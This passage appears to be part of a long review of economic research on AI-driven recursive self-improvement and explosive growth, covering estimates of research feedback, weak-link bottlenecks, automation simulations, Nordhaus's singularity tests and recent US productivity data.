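Ord points out that the standard model describes an efficiency explosion, or a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. In the model, the same chips run more and more copies of an AI that never becomes cleverer. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because a real AI could also use its research to become more intelligent.

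Tadepalli has the opposite worry. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, yet some number could if only the total quantity of research labour mattered. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a given amount of computing produces on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone leave research held back by the tasks that still need people. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks and the total supply of AI labour never grows.

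He measured efficiency mainly by the computing a model needs to reach a fixed score on a science test, supplemented by estimates from training. Combining these, he estimates that efficiency improves 2.5-fold each year while research staff grows 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07. He measured capability by the length of task that AI can complete half the time, using figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Based on how he estimates research work divides into long and short tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46 percent of the trend to software and estimates capability returns of 3.45.

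Both numbers exceed one, but their 95 percent intervals run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 49 percent of the draws produced an explosion, though he warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of draws, which is the more robust result.

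The efficiency result depends heavily on what counts as research input. Tadepalli counts staff, while Cunningham and colleagues also count experimental computing and assume research effort triples each year. With that figure, Tadepalli's efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.84, and his central case no longer produces explosive growth. His model also leaves out any shortage of computing for training and experiments, so it tests only whether AI can replace researchers' thinking.

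### How strong the loop is now

Recursive self-improvement usually means AI helping to build better AI. Some writers use the term for any technology that contributes to its own progress, and others only for one that has fully automated its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing stopped growing. Full automation does not guarantee this, because diminishing returns could still stop the acceleration.

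They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that the loop sustains itself if one extra point on the index makes research about 15 percent more productive. That gain would make software about 15 percent more efficient, which would add roughly one more point.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so the survey implies that each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. The researchers think even this is probably too high. At 9 percent, one point of progress leads to a little under 0.6 of a further point, so the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

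But an average over 16 points may not reflect a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, it would have averaged 19 percent per point over those eight, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the return has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, provides more direct evidence. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably caused most of the increase. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders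 cannot check much of the reasoning.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a doubling of the pace does not show that the acceleration compounds, because the pace would double both in an explosive feedback loop and in some loops that level off. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, for example, if each point of capability gain led to a little under 0.6 of a point more, capabilities would eventually grow slightly more than twice as fast as they would without the loop, and the pace would then level off.

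The finding does weigh against the most pessimistic views about computing shortages. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if more research labour has already doubled the pace, computing power for experiments cannot be as tight a limit as some economists have claimed. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow progress later, and the finding raised his confidence in early automation of AI research more than in an explosion afterwards.

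Others doubt that the loop caused the doubling. After METR's report, the blogger nostalgebraist noted in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 looks similar and could be the same one-time gain, arriving later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

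### The fall in pretraining loss

A measure that excludes this kind of training could help separate the explanations. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning, which companies use to teach models to solve problems and write code.

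In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) compared the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. They found that the loss abruptly began falling faster in February 2026. Log-perplexity, a standard form of the loss, had been falling by about 0.022 a year and then fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Perplexity itself, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between for its next word, had been shrinking by 2 percent a year and then shrank by 14 percent a year.

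This is what a strengthening loop would look like, and the 2024 gain from reasoning cannot account for it directly. But there is a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of human research and a stock of unused computing power all at once.

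If a backlog is driving the faster fall in loss, the decline should soon slow again as the backlog runs out. If AI research is driving it, the faster fall should continue even when computing and staff grow no faster than before. Less than a year of data after the bend is too little to tell which explanation is right, and OpenAI's record alone does not show how much computing or labour went into each model.

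### Faster AI without faster growth

If AI research did cause the fall in loss, the fall would be evidence about software research, the f_S/β_S term of the condition. It would be almost no evidence about f_Y, the share of ordinary production that AI does, and f_Y has the most influence on whether GDP responds. OpenAI measured the loss on computer code, which is also what AI researchers work with.

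Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow kind has to improve for the research loop to accelerate. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, concentrated in work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Progress could still spread beyond these fields, for example if a narrow system discovered how to make models learn from very few examples.

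The money for the loop need not come from GDP growth either. An AI company can buy more chips with its revenue, which has roughly tripled each year across the industry, or with money raised on investors' expectations. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

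The 2026 condition implies that AI progress raises output only weakly when little work is automated. Suppose AI does 5 percent of the work in production and in general research, as in the six-year simulation. A thousandfold increase in the AI workforce would then raise output by about 70 percent, even after capital and technology had fully adjusted. Raising output tenfold would take an AI workforce about ten trillion times as large, and limits on chips or algorithms could easily stop the process long before then. If AI did half the work, the same thousandfold increase would raise output about 200-fold.

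## How unautomated tasks hold back growth

The condition for explosive growth in the previous section assumes an elasticity of one between tasks, so plentiful work of one kind can always make up for scarce work of another. When the elasticity is below one, plentiful work can't always do this, so an intelligence explosion could give machines almost unlimited productivity in the tasks they perform and still leave the economy only moderately richer. Economists noticed this problem in the performing arts long before AI.

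### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol used live music to explain why some services keep getting more expensive. Playing a string quartet still takes four musicians about as long as it did in Beethoven's day. Car factories make far more cars per worker than they used to, so carmakers can afford higher wages. Orchestras have to raise pay too, or lose their musicians to better-paid work, so the price of a concert rises relative to the price of a car. This is called Baumol's cost disease, and it also affects schools, hospitals and hairdressers.

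The same process slows growth. In a simple example, a society has 100 workers, each of whom can make one car or give one concert a year, and it wants equal numbers of both. At first, 50 people work in each trade and produce 50 cars and 50 concerts. If carmaking becomes ten times as productive, nine workers can make all the cars while the other 91 give concerts, so there are about 91 of each. Another tenfold improvement raises output only to about 99 of each. Further progress in carmaking can't raise it past 100, because almost everyone is already giving concerts.

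The limit is strict here because the society insists on one concert per car. If people would accept more cars and less music, or listen to recordings instead, output could keep growing. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, measures this flexibility. It is zero in the example, and whenever it is below one, the slowest-improving tasks eventually limit total output.

### The gain from unlimited AI

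Suppose output Y depends on X, the tasks that AI does, and N, all the other tasks:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = s·X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s)·N^((σ−1)/σ)

If X, N and Y all start at 1, s is the share of income that X earns. The algebra is simplest when σ is 0.5, because the exponents are then −1 and the equation becomes 1/Y = s/X + (1−s)/N. Now let X grow without limit while N stays at 1. The term s/X shrinks to zero, which leaves 1/Y = 1−s, so output rises to 1/(1−s) and stops. For any σ below one, the same steps give

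Y = (1−s)^(σ/(σ−1))

Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive this result in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* and call the tasks that limit output weak links. The gains are easier to judge as annual growth rates. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) recommend starting from how much richer people will be in 15 years and working backwards to the growth rate. Output must grow 4.7 percent a year to double in that time.

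| Income share of the tasks AI makes unlimited | Output multiple, σ = 0.2 | Output multiple, σ = 0.3 | Output multiple, σ = 0.5 | Annual growth if the σ = 0.5 gain takes 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 4.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 16.6% |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 35.9% |

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited software raises output by at most 2 percent in this table. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work, which is roughly what AGI could do without robots. They assume this work earns half of labour's income, or a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, an unlimited supply of it raises output by about 19 percent. If that gain is spread over 15 years, growth is 1.2 percentage points a year higher during that period only.

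Jones has since published an essay on the subject in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. According to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), a blog post by the journal's managing editor, the essay's result is also 19 percent, but for a case in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs. The formula gives the same result if σ is 0.2.

These figures understate the gain in one respect, because the formula holds all other inputs fixed. If AI did all cognitive work, the people who used to do it could take up nursing, building or repair. If they all did so, and were as productive as the people already in those jobs, the labour available for the remaining tasks would double. With σ at 0.3, output would then rise by about 48 percent instead of 19. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes years, so the lower figure is a better guide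 to the early effects and the higher one to the later effects.

### How strong are the weak links?

Jones and Tonetti have no direct estimate of σ. They rely on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, including a review that puts this elasticity at about 0.3 and two recent papers that estimate it at between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates should be higher than σ because they also reflect firms automating whole tasks when wages rise, while σ measures only how well one task substitutes for another.

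They also point out that information technology's share of private business income rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have shifted their spending towards it as it got cheaper, and its share would have risen.

However, computing's share of income has fallen by less than a third since 2000. With σ at 0.3, a hundredfold drop in the price of computing would cut that share to about a twenty-fifth of its earlier level if firms used computers only for the same tasks as before. Firms must have kept finding new work for computers, which offset most of the effect of lower prices. So computers can become steadily more important even when σ is low, as long as they keep taking over new tasks.

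In this model, σ measures how easily the output of one task can replace the output of another. Better wiring, for example, does not reduce a house's need for a roof. Machines and people are already perfect substitutes within any task that machines can do, so AGI's ability to replace workers does not itself raise σ. AGI changes which tasks machines can do and how well they do them, so the speed of that change is the other quantity to measure.

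### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti estimated how fast automation advanced in US private business from 1950 to 2023, in agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and in computers, motor vehicles, retail trade and software from 1987 to 2017. Official statistics cover output, labour, capital and income shares but not which tasks machines do, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for a sector, such as attaching tyres in a car plant. The tool then estimated for each decade how far machines had taken over each task.

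By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, businesses automated an average of 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did, while computer manufacturers automated 4.2 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the tasks firms automate next use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. People need many hours for tasks they find hard, so those tasks should be among the first that firms automate.

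When a firm automates gradually, it replaces a worker once a machine becomes just as cheap, so the switch saves nothing at first. The benefit comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. In private business, machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. Capital earned 35 percent of income, so this advantage added about 1.3 points a year to growth, enough to explain all of the sector's 1.2 percent growth in total factor productivity (TFP). If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth since then.

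Much of this depends on ChatGPT's answers. When Jones and Tonetti halve ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. They plan to repeat the queries many times to estimate the error, but this would not reveal a bias that all the answers share. Checking a few sectors by hand would be a better test.

The main results have also changed. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation. The February abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), puts the advantage of machines at 5 points or more, compared with 3 or more in the March draft, though the two versions measure it slightly differently.

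### Two simulations

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti turn their account of the past into a model with a feedback loop, in which higher output funds more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They run the model at two speeds.

In one version, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth then rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been without that acceleration.

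In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer sector. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, a finite-time singularity, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3 percent of tasks always need them, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. The economy then hardly grows despite having nearly unlimited machines, which is an extreme case of Baumol's cost disease.

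The fast version is more useful as a test of the mechanism than as a forecast, because its starting growth rate is twice the long-run US trend. It shows that weak links can delay an explosion by decades even when the feedback is strong. The feedback in this version is 2.06 on Jones and Tonetti's measure, where any value above one leads to an explosion.

In the slow version, the feedback is 0.95, close to the threshold. Growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, after a transition so long that it hardly begins this century. The paper's rough formula for the feedback also implies that if the elasticity σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, with the same automation rate, the feedback in the slow version would be about 1.3 and growth would explode there as well. Published estimates of the elasticity vary too widely to rule that out. The forecast for the next few decades is more reliable than the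 one for the distant future, because even an explosive version of the model starts slowly.

The March draft includes a warning that its numbers may change, and a new draft followed in May. The slides for a talk that month, Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, show growth in the fast version reaching 13 percent, up from just under 10 in the March draft. In the slow version, growth rises from 2 percent to 2.3, 2.6 and then 3.0 percent, with each of the last three figures 0.1 percentage points higher than in March.

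### The race between automation and weak links

Davidson and colleagues proved that weak links do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. A simplified version of Jones and Tonetti's model shows how fast that is. Suppose machines can already produce unlimited amounts of every task they do, and people divide their time equally among the tasks that are left. If machines do a share m of all tasks, output per person is proportional to

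(1−m)^(−1/(1−σ))

When machines take over a task, the people who did it move to the remaining tasks, as the carmakers did when they became musicians. The weak links get stronger because more people work on each of them. If σ is 0.3 and machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the historical rate, output per person grows by 2.5 percent a year. If they take over 4.2 percent each year, the rate in the computer sector, it grows by about 6 percent a year.

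Growth of 30 percent a year requires machines to take over 17 percent of the remaining tasks every year, ten times the historical rate. After a decade, people would be doing about a sixth of the tasks they do now. The required rate is 12 percent if σ is 0.5 and 19 percent if σ is 0.2, so even a large error in σ matters less here than an error in the speed of automation. Growth is fast but steady if the rate stays constant, and the rate has to keep rising for growth to keep accelerating, which is what Davidson and colleagues mean by "explosive".

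How long explosive growth can last depends on how many tasks machines can never do. Suppose people start with 19 percent of tasks, as Jones and Tonetti estimate for 2023, and machines can never do the last 5 percent. If people's share falls by 17 percent a year, it will reach 5 percent in a little over seven years. Output per person will have risen almost sevenfold by then, and growth will drop to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. Explosive growth could therefore be brief and end without a singularity.

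In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey objects that Jones and Tonetti calibrated their model on more than 40 years of data, although the important news about AI comes from the last three to five. In their model, new ideas improve productivity across all tasks according to a fixed pattern. Coey expects companies to aim their research at the bottlenecks instead, because removing those is most profitable. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model. Their numbers would grow with investment in AI, which would directly relieve the shortage of human labour that holds back growth.

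The argument about incentives is weaker than it looks because care and construction have been expensive for decades. People already had a strong financial incentive to automate them, and the historical automation rate includes the results of their efforts. A stronger argument is that general-purpose AI might make such efforts succeed where they used to fail, though data from before 2023 can't show whether it will. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

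In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines get better at a task as data about it accumulate, with diminishing returns. When tasks are complements, firms put more of their capital into tasks for which data are scarce. Machines then improve at the next tasks to be automated about as quickly as at those they already do, and the spread of automation outweighs the Baumol effect. Capital's share of income rises as a result. The model does not show whether real firms can gather data on nursing or plumbing fast enough for this to happen.

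A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor gives the most specific reason to expect a break with the past. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fast version, and attributes nearly all of the difference to robots. Jones and Tonetti list work that people might do for at least several more decades, such as calming a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten. The blogger expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The blogger thinks robot software is no longer the main obstacle and ordinary hardware engineering will overcome the rest.

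This is the right point to dispute, since a general-purpose robot would remove thousands of weak links at once, making the gradual history of automation a poor guide to what follows. But the prediction depends heavily on one date. σ would also still matter once human labour was no longer the weak link, although the blogger argues otherwise and expects energy to be a more typical constraint after 2030. If energy and other scarce materials earned 5 percent of income and could not expand at all, making everything else unlimited would multiply output by 20 with σ at 0.5 but by only 3.6 with σ at 0.3. Supplies would in fact expand, and how fast they did would then set the pace of growth.

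### Five assumptions and a bet

Moll and Imas agree with the optimists about technology. They call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in capabilities is already under way. They also accept that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth with parameters that look harmless. Yet they consider growth above 10 percent in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. In their view, double-digit growth needs five assumptions to hold together:

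- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce, instead of on goods and services that still depend on messy jobs, human relationships or scarce physical inputs.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value.
- Technology itself grows explosively because AI automates research.

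The spending assumption applies the idea of weak links to what consumers buy. A family that gets its software, legal advice and entertainment almost free may spend the savings on a house near the sea or a private tutor. So even if machines can do a large share of what people bought in 2026, they may be able to do a much smaller share of what people buy in 2040. The formula for unlimited AI captures part of this shift, because the share of spending on cheap tasks falls when σ is below one, but it leaves out any change in tastes as people get richer.

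Weak demand is a less obvious obstacle to growth. In most growth models, there are always enough buyers, because all income is either spent or saved and all saving becomes investment. In practice, firms build factories and data centres only if they expect customers. If wages fall while profits rise, those customers have to be the owners of capital, other firms or the state.

Cyber incidents matter more in an economy with weak links. In an essay with the same title as his slides, Jones warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward, since damage to one link can cause large losses. In the production function above, with software again at 2 percent of income and σ at 0.3, unlimited software would raise output by about 0.9 percent, while losing 90 percent of existing software would cut output roughly in half. But a single attack lowers output only once. To keep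 growth at 10 percent a year instead of 15, attacks would have to reduce output by about another 4 percent every year.

The assumption about research may not be necessary, because growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's model passes 30 percent a year without any technological progress. Rapid research is one of several ways to speed up growth, as it would make digital workers cheaper.

The five assumptions are also not independent. An AI good enough to automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere, and fast growth would itself encourage firms to invest. Multiplying separate probabilities would therefore make double-digit growth look less likely than it is. If each assumption had an 80 percent chance of holding, for example, multiplying would give only about a one-in-three chance that all five hold. Moll and Imas don't multiply the probabilities this way, and they stress that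 the uncertainty around their own numbers is enormous.

Moll has bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which the parties agreed to on X in mid-August. The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on that outcome, while Moll staked $40,000 and Andrew Ho $200,000 against it.

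At these odds, the fast-growth side makes money on average if the chance of such a year is above 20 percent, so its members can consider the bet a good one even if they think they will probably lose. Moll could also win the bet even if he and Imas were wrong about double-digit growth, for example if growth reached 12 percent in 2033.

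## Can a coming singularity be seen in economic data?

GDP figures can show whether explosive growth has happened, but only afterwards. Governments and investors would like some warning. Nordhaus worked out what else should change in an economy heading for a singularity, defined here as growth above 20 percent a year, and looked for those changes in US data.

### A model with early signs

Nordhaus's model has two inputs. One is information capital, such as computers and software. The other is labour, which stands for everything else and stays fixed. Information capital becomes 10 percent more effective every year, and the economy invests a constant share of its output in more of it. Output then grows at

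α × (10% + growth of the capital stock)

where α is information capital's share of income. If α is 20 percent and the stock grows by 3 percent a year, output grows by 2.6 percent. If α is 80 percent and the stock grows by 15 percent, output grows by 20 percent.

The elasticity of substitution determines which way α moves. Nordhaus sets it at 1.25, so as information capital gets cheaper, firms buy so much more that their total spending on it rises, and so does α. Faster growth then pays for more investment, which is why growth takes off after about 70 years in his simulation. With an elasticity of one, α stays constant and growth is steady. Below one, α shrinks towards zero and labour limits growth.

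Decades before growth reaches 20 percent in the accelerating case, the data should show capital's share of income rising, productivity growth picking up, and information capital growing faster than other capital.

### Six tests on older data

| What the model predicts | US evidence | Nordhaus's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Estimates from 0.66 to 1.12 for 1948–2014 | Ambiguous |
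| Faster productivity growth | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Rising capital share of income | Up about 0.47 points a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell by 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Information capital a growing share of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% of private capital in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Weakly positive |
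| Unmeasured computing gains appearing as productivity in other industries | No broad acceleration in 1987–2014 | Negative |

The elasticity matters most and is the hardest to estimate. Nordhaus puts it at 1.08 if he assumes that technology has improved capital and labour equally, and at 0.66 if he lets technology steadily favour one of them. This assumption determines whether his estimate implies acceleration or stagnation. For information capital alone, his estimates since 1929 are mostly above one, but for computers they fell to 0.6 in 2000–2015.

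Other trends were slowing when they should have been speeding up. The stock of computers grew 21 percent a year faster than output in the 1990s but only 6 percent faster in 2000–2012. Even the positive results imply a long wait. Information-processing equipment and intellectual property together made up 4.6 percent of private capital in 1960 and 10.1 percent in 2012. If their share kept growing at that pace, it would reach 80 percent around 2150.

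Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near". His data end between 2012 and 2015, before large language models arrived, so the conclusion needs checking against newer figures.

### Productivity has recovered to its average

Output per hour in US nonfarm business rose by 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December. The preliminary estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was slightly lower. Since late 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle and 2.2 percent since 1947. Growth has picked up since the 2010s, but only to about its post-war average.

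These figures do not extend Nordhaus's series. His 1.0 percent is growth in TFP, while these figures measure growth in output per hour, which also rises when workers get more equipment. Part of the apparent acceleration from 1.0 percent for 2000–2014 to 2.4 percent for 2026 therefore comes from the change of definition.

*Q1 2026*, a productivity review, argues that US productivity is reviving. It puts the trend at 2.5 percent early in the year, the strongest since the revival of 1997–2005, but describes AI adoption as still limited. In Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the productivity gains so far predate AI. If he is right, something other than AI caused the improvement, and AI's contribution is still to come.

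Growth in a single quarter is a poor guide to whether a singularity is coming. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows growth of 0.1 percent, 4 percent and 0.2 percent in different quarters of 2025. Revisions can also be large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated third-quarter productivity growth at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, then raised the estimate to 4.9 percent a month later.

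### When would capital's share reach 80 percent?

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. He extended the upward trend since 2000, 0.47 percentage points a year, and found that the share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. This implies that the share was about 40 percent in 2015, since a 40-point rise at that rate takes 85 years.

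The labour share has fallen since then. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports another measure, in which employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income earned in producing GDP.

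The Labor Department's measure covers only the business sector and includes estimated wages for the self-employed (WSWS, 2026). The broader measure covers the whole economy and excludes those estimates.

Older values for the business series come from Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) and *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. The table counts all non-labour income as capital income and extends each trend in a straight line.

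| Series | Capital's share at the start | Latest share | Points a year | Reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's trend for the whole economy since 2000 | – | about 40% (2015) | 0.47 | about 2100 |
| Business sector since late 1960 | 33.8% | 47.3% | 0.21 | about 2185 |
| Business sector since 2000 | about 37% | 47.3% | 0.39 | about 2110 |
| Nordhaus's 2015 level joined to the 2026 share of gross domestic income | about 40% | 50.4% | 0.92 | about 2060 |

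The last row shows capital gaining ten points in 11 years, but most of that gain comes from joining two definitions, which is an easy mistake to make. The business labour share has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so it can't have lost much more than four points over the same period. On a consistent series, a decade of new data leaves Nordhaus's date roughly where it was.

A more serious problem with the date is that α in the model is the share of information capital, while the official statistics also count houses, factories and oil wells. If all of that capital improved by 10 percent a year and earned 47 percent of income, the improvement alone would add 4.7 points to annual growth, but business output grew by only 2.6 percent over the past year. Information technology's share of private business income is about 3 percent by Jones and Tonetti's figures, and it has fallen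 since the dot-com boom. Using that share changes the test result from weakly positive to negative.

### Other reasons for the falling labour share

The New York Fed's economists find nothing unusual in the recent decline. The labour share was steady at around 63 percent for most of the post-war period and began falling in the early 2000s. After the pandemic it settled 1.6 percentage points below its previous level, much as it did in recoveries before 2000. Almost all of the fall happened within industries, and very little came from output moving to industries that use less labour.

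Nordhaus's model can account for a fall of that size too. With an elasticity of 1.25, each 1 percent rise in output per worker lowers the labour share by about 0.2 percent. Output per hour rose by about 15 percent between late 2019 and early 2026, so a labour share of 55 percent should have fallen by about 1.5 points. That is close to the actual fall, but the formula fails badly on earlier data. Output per hour roughly tripled between 1947 and 2000, which should have cut the labour share from 63 percent to 50, but the share hardly moved.

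A falling labour share is weak evidence for an approaching singularity. The New York Fed's post mentions market dominance by "superstar" firms and higher profit margins among the explanations economists have studied, and neither requires growth to accelerate.

### The investment boom

Investment in computing has changed most since Nordhaus wrote. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Software investment grew by 9.6 percent and total business investment by 12.7 percent, its fastest pace since 2020. These figures come from the government's first estimate.

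Investment figures cannot go straight into Nordhaus's tests, which use the stock of capital, because investment is the flow of new purchases and part of it only replaces old machines. Still, the boom shows how easily his long waiting times could shrink. Computers were 0.5 percent of private capital in 2012. If the value of that stock grew by 37 percent a year while other capital grew by 2 percent, computers would make up 80 percent of all capital in about 22 years, compared with the century or more that he calculated for information capital. One quarter's pace is unlikely to last that long, but extrapolating from 1960–2012 is no safer if the trend has broken.

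Building data centres also raises GDP before the computers inside them have done any useful work. When a company spends $100 million on construction, the spending counts towards GDP at once. If it spends another $100 million on imported chips, investment rises by that amount, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, so GDP does not change. Rainey notes that imports of AI-related goods weighed on growth in the third quarter. A building boom can therefore lift GDP growth for a few years even if AI disappoints. For a singularity to be approaching, the finished machines would have to raise output enough to pay for still more machines.

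### Singularities that the tests would miss

In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson accepts that the data contradict most of Nordhaus's predictions and adds that the best estimates put the elasticity between labour and capital below one. But he points out that Nordhaus's model is far from the only economic model of a singularity, and he challenges readers to find a simple one that fits the data better.

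Tests based on TFP and elasticity could both miss the kinds of explosion modelled in earlier sections. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, TFP growth could stay at zero throughout an explosion, so a TFP test would be negative. Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth assumes an elasticity of exactly one, so the elasticity test would miss it. Nordhaus's results are evidence against a gradual takeover by ever-cheaper computers, but they have little bearing on a feedback loop that starts when AI automates research.

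Such a loop could also run for some time before it affected national statistics. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and productivity growth revived only about a decade later. Firms have to reorganise their work around a new technology before it raises their output.

### How late would an observer know?

Even someone who saw every advance in AI would need time to tell an explosion from steady progress. Li and colleagues calculate how much time in their October 2026 paper. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, and each multiplies AI's capability by the same factor. An observer has to judge whether the gaps between improvements are getting shorter on average or a few were short by chance.

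The answer depends on how large each improvement is. Li and colleagues illustrate the model with published estimates of the strength of the feedback and an initial doubling time of four and a half months. If each improvement doubles capability, the expected wait for the singularity starts at 19 months. An observer who accepts a 5 percent chance of error needs about nine improvements to decide whether a singularity is coming. By then capability has risen 512-fold, and the expected time left is about seven weeks.

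Smaller improvements give an earlier warning. If each improvement raises capability by 1 percent, the paper's formula implies that the observer could decide after about 130 improvements. Capability would have risen less than fourfold by then, and about ten months would remain.

These results assume an unusually well-informed observer, who knows the initial pace of progress and how much the pace would rise with each improvement. Li and colleagues suggest that an observer who did not know the initial pace would need about 60 percent more improvements, though they have not proved this. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations would be enough. Li and colleagues stress that their numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

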